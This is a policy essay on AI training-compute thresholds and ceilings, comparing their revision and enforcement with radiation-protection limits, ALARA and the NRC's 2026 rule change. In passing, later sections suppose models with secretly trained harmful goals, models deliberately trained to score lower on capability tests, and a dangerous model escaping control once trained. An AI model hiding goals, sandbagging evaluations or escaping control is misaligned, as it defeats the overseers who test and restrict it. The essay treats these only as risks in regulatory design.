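According to a note by Willison (2025), Anthropic said in March 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not count as a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger. But Anthropic co-founders Kaplan and Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP.

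According to 机器之心, Kaplan says that better algorithms have recently contributed more to capability than larger training runs have. He thinks a developer could remain among the leaders without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if it put no limit on the speed of its research. If he is right, a ceiling at that level might hardly slow the best developers.

The word "most" leaves some doubt about the very strongest models. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion of the disclosure, backslashN notes that the figure includes post-training and calls the news bad for international agreements that rely on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov replies that Anthropic's top models may well have taken more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods have since become about three times as efficient, which would let a developer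 match it now with 10^26. These guesses illustrate how effective compute works. On these estimates, the most dangerous capabilities might still require a great deal of compute if they need a model much stronger than Fable 5.

The disclosure matters because two laws already in force, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use 10^26 FLOP to define frontier models. McCandlish said that this threshold could miss highly capable models and that relying on it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, but it now recommends 10^25 for large developers.

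If the estimates of algorithmic progress are right, a tenfold cut to 10^25 FLOP would still leave the threshold looser today than 10^26 was when President Biden's executive order introduced it in October 2023. After three years of threefold annual progress, the threshold would have to be about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to catch models of the same capability. After three years of sixfold annual progress, it would have to be about 5 × 10^23.

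David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, thinks a threshold of 10^25 FLOP is far too low. In October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported his objection to a draft bill in Congress that he said Anthropic had written. He accepted that some of its ideas might be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but said the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he put the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. He argued that rich companies could afford to comply, while start-ups and independent developers would struggle.

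Sacks made the second set of remarks on 30 November, four days before Anthropic's disclosure undermined the figure of 10^27. If some of the most capable models take less than a tenth of that compute to train, a threshold of 10^25 is much closer to the frontier than he supposed. McCandlish also expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That makes it harder to read the proposal as an attempt to burden rivals, although a fixed cost is still a smaller burden on a large firm.

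Sacks's argument about what happens later is better supported. If a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, one of 10^25 costs perhaps ten million, which a well-funded start-up can already afford. More start-ups will cross the threshold as chips get cheaper, but the models they train will also be better. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP two years from now will match one that would take 9 × 10^25 today.

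Whether such a start-up deserves scrutiny depends on what the threshold is for. If lawmakers want to watch whichever companies are in the lead, the threshold should rise as the leaders use more compute, and Sacks has a good case. If they want to watch every model that can cause a particular kind of harm, the threshold should fall, and it will cover smaller and smaller firms. A law could exempt developers below a certain revenue, which would remove much of the cost to start-ups, but it would miss a dangerous model from a small company.

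A compute ceiling has no such choice. Its purpose is to prevent a level of capability, so it has to fall.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

There is good evidence that A varies with the size of the training run, although the calculations so far treat it as constant. According to Forethought's summary, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the measured progress came from a few improvements that help large runs much more than small ones.

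The most important advance was the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. In the paper's experiments, switching to the transformer increased compute efficiency by a factor of 6 at about 10^15 FLOP and 28 at about 10^17. The paper extrapolates this to about 91 at the scale researchers used when they introduced the transformer in 2017. A later advance, known as Chinchilla, was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. It made almost no difference at 10^20 FLOP but increases efficiency by a factor of ten or more for the largest models.

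Smaller improvements added less than expected. One group of changes to the transformer gave a combined factor of only 1.3, though their separate effects suggested 3.5.

Efficiency therefore depends on the size of the run as well as the date:

E = C × A(C, t)

According to the paper, the total gain from algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2025 was 21,400-fold (about 3.5-fold a year) as developers scaled up, but would have been only 155-fold (about 1.9-fold a year) for a developer who stayed at 10^18 FLOP throughout. At the slower rate, a tenfold margin would last 3.7 years instead of 1.8. Almost all of the slower progress came from the switch to the transformer, so the margin might last much longer without another discovery of that kind.

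This is probably the best technical argument for a compute ceiling. If developers can't scale up, they lose the part of algorithmic progress that depends on scaling up. The argument also supports a ceiling well below today's largest runs, because methods that work well at 10^26 FLOP would lose some of their advantage at 10^24. But 10^18 FLOP is a millionth of MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10^24, so the rate of 1.9 does not carry over directly. Developers at 10^24 would also already get much of the benefit of the transformer and Chinchilla.

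Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the correction is small for the estimates AI companies use. Davidson asks whether AI could rapidly improve itself without more chips, which raises the same question about progress at a fixed amount of compute. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the new model with the old methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3.

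To remove the effect of scale, the company should test the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result, the gain is 2.5, and a tenfold margin would last 2.5 years instead of 1.9. The correction is modest because the company's compute only tripled between the two models. Gundlach and colleagues' correction is much larger because they compared methods over eight years, during which compute grew far more.

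Both analyses can be right. Estimates that compare today's methods with very old ones exaggerate progress under a ceiling the most, so regulators have the most reason to distrust them. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the corrected figures, which would settle much of the question.

Nobody has measured the effect of scale so carefully for later stages of training. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably also works better on larger models, because a model has to succeed occasionally before a developer can reward success. In contrast, some evidence suggests that removing low-quality text helps small runs but may harm very large ones, which have enough compute to learn from everything. A ceiling would not limit improvements that work best in small runs.

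Compute also affects how quickly researchers find new methods. Kaplan still considers it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies use huge amounts for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A ceiling on individual runs does not limit the total compute used for this work. A company barred from one run of 10^26 FLOP could use the same chips for a hundred runs of 10^24 or ten thousand of 10^22, and might discover better methods sooner than before. But if the benefits of the most valuable discoveries appear only at large scale, many of these experiments would be uninformative. To slow research reliably, a government would need to limit a company's total research compute as well as the size of each run.

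### Lowering the ceiling every year

The obvious remedy is to lower the ceiling on a schedule. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a ceiling that starts at 10^24 FLOP would fall to 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two. Nobody would have to decide again each year where danger begins, because the schedule is only meant to keep the permitted level of capability constant.

A regulator needs to know g to set the schedule, and an error in g compounds every year. Suppose the ceiling falls threefold a year while efficiency grows sixfold. The effective compute that the law permits then doubles every year, and after four years it is 16 times what the regulator intended. If the ceiling instead falls sixfold a year while efficiency grows threefold, the law permits only a sixteenth of the intended amount after four years.

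The people who know most about g work for the companies that a ceiling would restrict, and they have commercial reasons to keep quiet. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR unusually good access to judge how much AI was speeding up its research, but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers. That reason is sensible, and perhaps even safety-minded, but ICRP could not have based its dose limits on medical records that only the owners of nuclear plants could publish.

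The rate may also change. McCandlish expects progress to accelerate as AI takes over more of the work of improving algorithms. But in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments, the blogger points out that Anthropic's rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025, just as OpenAI's had in 2024. OpenAI's acceleration coincided with its first reasoning models, when AI was not much help with research, so Anthropic's might be the same one-off effect arriving later. On either interpretation, a schedule based on the older rate would be too slow, but only McCandlish's implies that the problem would steadily worsen.

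Enforcement becomes harder each time the ceiling is lowered. In a year, 16 H100s can perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP at the speed that Scher and colleagues assume. With threefold progress, the ceiling would fall to that level in under eight months, after which a group could break the law by running the permitted number of unmonitored chips for a year. The government could reduce that number, but within about two and a half years it would have to monitor even single chips. Scher and colleagues say that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if progress continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor them all, and think it would be wrong to try. Barnett similarly concludes that compute limits would probably become unworkable once one consumer graphics card was enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

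A falling ceiling would also prohibit work that used to be legal. A hospital group that trained a diagnostic model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP in the first months of the treaty would need a special exemption to retrain it on data from new patients a year later. People who stay below a radiation limit don't face this problem, because the dose they receive from the same machine next year will be just as safe.

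### Restricting research

The treaty's restrictions on research are meant to stop A from growing instead. Scher and colleagues admit that such restrictions are "controversial and normally a bad idea", but think a compute limit would not be enough by itself.

Sudden discoveries are a concern as well as steady progress. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another discovery of that size would reduce a tenfold margin to a factor of about 1.4. An entirely different approach to AI might need far less compute than current methods, in which case a compute ceiling would offer little protection.

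The restrictions would not have to work perfectly. If they cut the annual gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, a tenfold margin would last 5.7 years instead of 2.1. If they cut it to 1.2-fold, the margin would last more than twelve years.

Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments could look for forbidden research by interviewing these people, protecting whistleblowers and using intelligence services. An unfamiliar technique in a monitored training run would also suggest that someone had been doing such research. Barnett agrees that a government would have trouble recruiting many leading researchers into a secret programme unnoticed. But researchers might move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and states that keep inspectors out of military data centres would probably keep them out of classified research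 too.

AI may be the greater difficulty, because interviewing researchers accomplishes little if models do the research, and the treaty would let people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues considered this acceptable in August 2025 because those models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research by much. By December 2026, McCandlish was describing AI as starting to take on that research. Barnett notes that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may need only a few to run, so governments would find it much harder to control its use than its training.

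Restrictions on research also have drawbacks whether or not they succeed. More efficient training makes harmless models cheaper and saves electricity, and the same improvement often helps both medical and general-purpose models. Scher and colleagues hope the rules could be narrow but accept that they might have to be fairly broad within AI. Radiation protection has never required similar restrictions. Research on how radiation damages cells makes dose limits more accurate, so regulators pay for it.

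The evidence on scale offers a partial solution. Forethought argues that if most improvements need large training runs, a firm ceiling would itself slow progress, and governments would have less need to police research. It also argues that restricting research while letting training runs keep growing would fail, because the advantages of new methods would become too large to overlook. At today's scale, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by such a wide margin that somebody would have discovered the transformer by now.

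How much research a government needs to restrict therefore depends on how much progress remains possible at the ceiling, and that is still uncertain. Waiting for a better estimate is risky because algorithmic progress, according to Barnett, is almost impossible to reverse. Governments can't make people forget a published method, though they can still collect untracked chips at great expense.

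## Revising the limit and reducing exposure below it

A compute ceiling would need frequent revision to keep up with better algorithms, and radiation protection has decades of practice in revising limits. It also doesn't rely on limits alone, because ICRP pairs them with ALARA, the duty to keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable. ALARA applies whenever a plant plans a repair, so protection can improve even if the dose limit stays the same for a generation.

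Most nuclear workers receive far less radiation than the law allows. The average worker in INWORKS, a study of three countries' nuclear industries, accumulated 17.7 mGy over a career, which is less than ICRP would permit in an average year (20 mSv). The limit alone does not explain doses that low. ALARA is part of the reason, but many jobs in the industry also involve little radiation anyway.

In principle, ALARA asks whether a reduction in dose is worth its price. AIP, the American Institute of Physics, reports that the NRC's latest proposal uses $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable cost. One person-rem is 10 mSv received by one person, or 1 mSv received by each of ten. ICRP's rounded figure of 5 percent per sievert for deaths turns this into a price for preventing one death:

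$5,200 ÷ (0.01 Sv × 0.05 per Sv) = $10.4 million

Suppose a $50,000 shield would spare a repair crew 5 person-rem over the shield's lifetime. The avoided dose is worth $26,000, so the employer can reasonably do without the shield.

The limits themselves change very slowly. In 1991 the NRC adopted most of the advice that ICRP had published in 1977. Its staff began another update in 2002, to match the recommendations ICRP was then preparing. In 2012 the commissioners refused to consider a lower limit for workers. A request for comments in 2014 drew about 3,000 form letters and 90 individual replies, most of them unfavourable. The NRC abandoned the update in 2016.

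Pressure to loosen the limits also failed. In 2015 the NRC received three petitions to stop relying on the linear no-threshold (LNT) model. The petitioners wanted to double the limit for workers to 100 mSv a year and give the public the same limit, partly on the theory that small doses are good for people. The NRC refused in 2021, noting that no authoritative scientific body supported that theory as a basis for regulation.

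### The American dispute over ALARA

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, directing the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to reconsider both LNT and ALARA. The order's main purpose was to speed up reactor construction, with a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050. In its later proposal, the NRC also cited international competition in AI, which uses a great deal of electricity, as a reason for urgency.

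The Energy Department moved first, dropping ALARA in January 2026. The department's rules generally apply only to its own employees, contractors and federal facilities, according to Law360's *Radiation Standard Shift Might Add Complications For Cos*. The NRC's rules cover commercial reactors, hospitals and universities, so its July 2026 proposal matters much more.

The NRC proposed to remove ALARA but keep the linear model and the dose limits. The executive order had asked it to consider "determinate" limits, which prevent an injury by keeping the dose below a known threshold, as the limit for skin burns does. The NRC concluded that the science does not support such a limit for cancer. It cited an analysis which found that a threshold for cancer, if there is one, is no higher than 10 mSv. A limit that prevented all radiation-induced cancer would therefore have to be far stricter than the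 present 50 mSv a year for workers.

The NRC proposes replacing ALARA with a "graded approach", which the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes as a series of fixed doses that each trigger stronger protection. *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (Nuclear News, 2026) gives the NRC's examples. Workers might need radiation training at an expected dose of 1 mSv a year and individual monitoring at 5 mSv. At 50 mSv, the employer could apply a new extension that would let a worker receive up to 100 mSv in one year if the five-year average stayed within the annual limit.

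The NRC complains that inspectors and employers stopped asking whether a dose reduction was reasonable and came to expect one whenever it was possible. Companies often spend far more to avoid a given dose than the NRC's figures would justify. In *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era*, Nieh, the commission's chairman, argues that engineers can design safer plants when they know exactly what the regulator expects. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, reports that Nieh expects little change at existing large reactors and more benefit for companies designing small ones.

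The NRC forecasts savings of about $9.5 million a year across all the companies and institutions it regulates, which is surprisingly little if the rule was holding back an industry. If all of it went to the country's 94 or so reactors, each would save about $100,000 a year. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, told Nuclear News that the savings could disappear if workers asked for more pay because their doses had risen. The forecast may miss some of the gain from new reactor designs, but that gain is harder to check.

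Bahadori broadly supports the proposal and agrees that people have misinterpreted ALARA. Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University and ICRP member, also accepts a graded approach but thinks individual monitoring should begin at 1 mSv instead of 5. She objects to extending the annual limit without counting a worker's lifetime dose. The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former Environmental Protection Agency staff, calls the changes "deeply flawed" in its *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) and wants the NRC to start again or drop them. Representative Diana DeGette, a senior Democrat on health policy, told AIP that eliminating ALARA would be "reckless".

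The NRC would keep the public limit of 1 mSv but weaken the protection below it. Releases from a plant are now supposed to give its neighbours no more than 0.1 mSv a year. The NRC would raise this figure to 0.25 mSv, and a plant that exceeded it would only have to consider corrections that were worth their cost. The NRC estimates that the risk of a fatal cancer over 70 years at the permitted level would rise from 0.04 to 0.09 percent, an increase of about 1 in 2,000.

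Critics also doubt the process. Nuclear News' *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) reports that at an August meeting with more than 550 participants, an NRC official said extending the 45-day comment period would make it harder to carry out the executive order on time. Nieh (2026) turned down Senator Patty Murray's request for an extension. In September the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, concluded that Trump's orders had compromised the NRC's independence, partly because the White House must now approve its rules. Nieh disagreed, telling Murphy (2026) in *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* that the commission still makes its own decisions. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that in November the NRC also narrowed the work of its independent committee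 of reactor experts to new designs and important safety questions. The committee's chairman supported the change.

Even a presidential deadline has not made the process quick. The order required final rules by 23 November 2026 (NRC, 2026), but the commission had not issued the radiation rule by early December. In July the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which tracks the changes, listed 31 December as the expected date. By September its *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed 17 February 2027. Until then ALARA remains part of the NRC's regulations.

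When the NRC refused the petitions in 2021, it defended ALARA as a duty to make reasonable efforts, and it still considers that description correct. No discovery about radiation in the next five years showed that ALARA was unnecessary. By then the NRC had more experience of ALARA's costs, but it also had an order from the president. Scientific evidence still limited the change, because the commission had been invited to abandon LNT and found too little support for doing so. A compute ceiling would lack that protection, because officials who wanted to raise it would not have to explain away decades of medical records.

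### An ALARA duty for AI developers

Some proposals for AI resemble the NRC's graded approach. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, for example, would require approval and monitoring for the larger runs below its ceiling. But the ceiling itself gives a developer just below it no reason to reduce the danger further, whereas ALARA requires radiation exposure to be kept as far below the limit as is reasonably achievable.

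The literal counterpart of keeping radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable would be a duty to use as little training compute as reasonably achievable. This fits poorly because compute makes a model useful. A power station gains nothing from its workers' radiation dose, and a thicker shield doesn't reduce the electricity supply, so the only cost is the shield. A developer that halves its training compute usually gets a worse model. It would have to weigh the lost benefit against an unknown reduction in risk, and could nearly always argue that the last operation was worth including.

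Such a duty could also backfire. The easiest way to use less compute without losing capability is to train more efficiently, so the law would push developers towards the algorithmic progress that makes a compute ceiling less effective over time.

Medicine is a closer parallel, because doctors use radiation on purpose. A radiographer tries to use the smallest dose that gives a readable image, and a cancer specialist uses enough to kill the tumour while sparing the tissue around it. A developer building a model for one clear job, such as translating weather reports, could follow the radiographer's example and train the smallest model that does the job well. A general-purpose model has no equivalent point at which it is good enough, because customers will find uses for any extra ability.

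The cancer specialist's approach is more promising because it separates wanted effects from unwanted ones. A developer could remove detailed material on dangerous viruses from the training data, protect the model's parameters from theft, and cancel training runs that only duplicate earlier ones. These measures reduce risk with little loss of ordinary usefulness. British safety law already imposes this kind of duty on employers, who must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable" and may stop only when the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

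But someone still has to say when to stop. Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people, the figure assumed earlier for illustration, and a safeguard would cut that chance by a tenth. At $10.4 million for each death avoided, the safeguard is worth:

0.0001 × 8 billion × $10.4 million ≈ $8.3 trillion

If a safeguard is worth $8.3 trillion, almost any precaution would be reasonable. If the risk is a million times smaller, the same safeguard is worth only $8.3 million, and a developer might fairly refuse to pay for it. The NRC thinks ALARA has no clear stopping point even for radiation, where it can calculate a price per person-rem. An AI regulator would have to choose between the two values on the basis of opinion.

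European environmental law avoids this calculation for factories by requiring the "best available techniques", which roughly means matching the cleanest equipment that an industry can afford. Regulators therefore don't need to know how many people each tonne of smoke kills. A similar rule for AI could require every developer near the ceiling to match safeguards that another developer has shown to be workable. This would improve protection between revisions of the ceiling, although the safeguards of an entire industry can be inadequate.

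### Who changes the number, and how fast

The European Union can revise its 10^25 FLOP threshold fairly quickly. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can change the number by a "delegated act", a decision that does not need a new law, when technological change such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware makes the threshold out of date. The Commission consults experts from the member states and then adopts the change. It takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, a period either can extend by another three.

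Revision is slower under California's SB 53 because the legislature has to pass any change. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year in light of new evidence, including the 10^26 FLOP threshold, but it can only recommend changes.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the ceiling and be able to act quickly, but it gives no timetable. Its trigger for revision is more specific than the European one. The panel would give new models a broad set of capability tests and adjust the ceiling when a model reached a given score with less compute than the previous best. If models used to need 10^24 FLOP to score 60 and a new one needs only 4 × 10^23, the panel could lower the ceiling to 4 × 10^23. Unlike a fixed schedule, this approach doesn't require the panel to guess next year's rate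 of progress.

The panel would depend on developers to reveal their most efficient runs, though, and doing so would lower the ceiling for a developer's own next model. Soviet factory managers held back output for a similar reason: if they exceeded one year's target, they could expect a higher one the next. Developers could also train their models to do worse on the panel's tests. An inspector with access to training records would be more likely to notice this than a panel that sees only scores.

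The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would let a technical body of the participating countries revise the limit. Its inspectors would already be monitoring the larger permitted runs, so it should have good evidence of how much capability developers can get below the ceiling. It is less clear whether governments would let it act on that evidence. The American and Soviet limit on nuclear tests, signed in 1974, did not enter into force until 1990.

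The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, shows that international limits can move faster. Its members review the science at least every four years. A two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both richer and poorer countries can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. The tighter limits bind all members about six months later, including those that voted against them. A compute treaty could copy this procedure, though members of the Montreal Protocol usually gave up chemicals that industry could already replace.

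The next table compares these delays with the growth in training efficiency over the same periods, using two estimates from the previous section.

| Procedure | Delay counted | Efficiency gain at threefold a year | Efficiency gain at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | 3 to 6 months for objections | 1.3 to 1.7 times | 1.6 to 2.4 times |
| Vote under the Montreal Protocol | 6 months before it binds | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
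| California's review | 1 year between reviews | 3 times | 6 times |
| NRC's radiation rule | 21 months from the executive order to the planned final rule | 6.8 times | 23 times |

At threefold annual progress, a six-month delay uses about a quarter of the time a tenfold margin lasts. The NRC's 21 months would use more than four fifths of it, and at sixfold progress the margin would be gone several months before the new rule arrived. The European procedure is fast enough by the table's figures, but these leave out the time officials need to notice a problem, gather evidence and agree on a new number. The NRC spent fourteen years on that stage of its abandoned update.

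### When to raise a ceiling

Regulators may also want to relax a limit, which for radiation requires a deliberate decision. A compute ceiling loosens without one as algorithms improve, because the same amount of compute can then train a more capable model. A law that makes the ceiling very hard to change therefore doesn't stop the capability it permits from rising.

The best reason to raise a ceiling on purpose would be evidence that people can control stronger models. Pachocki's proposed limit on pretraining loss would end at a milestone of this sort, but that condition is only useful if somebody defines the milestone in advance. Otherwise, a company that wants to train its next model can decide that whatever it has just achieved is enough. The milestone might be, for example, that a developer finds all the harmful goals an independent team has secretly trained into twenty models.

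Even a demanding test would use models below the ceiling, and methods that expose their hidden goals might fail on a more capable model. A regulator could limit this danger by raising the ceiling in small steps and studying the new models after each one. Four threefold steps would raise it from 10^24 to about 8 × 10^25 FLOP and, with six months of study after each, would take two years. But if the first dangerous model can escape control as soon as someone trains it, small steps help only when models from the previous step give some warning.

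A ceiling that is easy to lower is usually also easy to raise. A body that could cut the ceiling to a third within three months to keep up with improving algorithms could also triple it after a change of government or a campaign by companies with billions of dollars at stake. Trump's order got further in fourteen months than the NRC's own staff had in fourteen years, and a president with different aims could have used the same power to make the rules stricter.

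One answer is to let the body lower the ceiling by a simple majority with immediate effect, but raise it only by a large majority, after publishing its evidence and giving outside experts several months to examine it. Lowering the ceiling by mistake deprives people of useful models for a while, and some of that loss is permanent, but after a mistaken increase developers may train and publish a model that nobody can recall.

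Whether unequal rules are wise depends on how likely that second mistake is to end in catastrophe. They would also turn ordinary measurement errors into a steady tightening, because every false alarm would lower the ceiling at once and each correction would take months. Someone who expects AI to resemble electricity would find this tightening hard to accept, and might prefer a ceiling that expires after two years unless a legislature renews it. Someone who shares MIRI's fears would see expiry as the greater danger, since the ceiling could then lapse because the legislature was deadlocked, without anyone having shown that larger models are safe.
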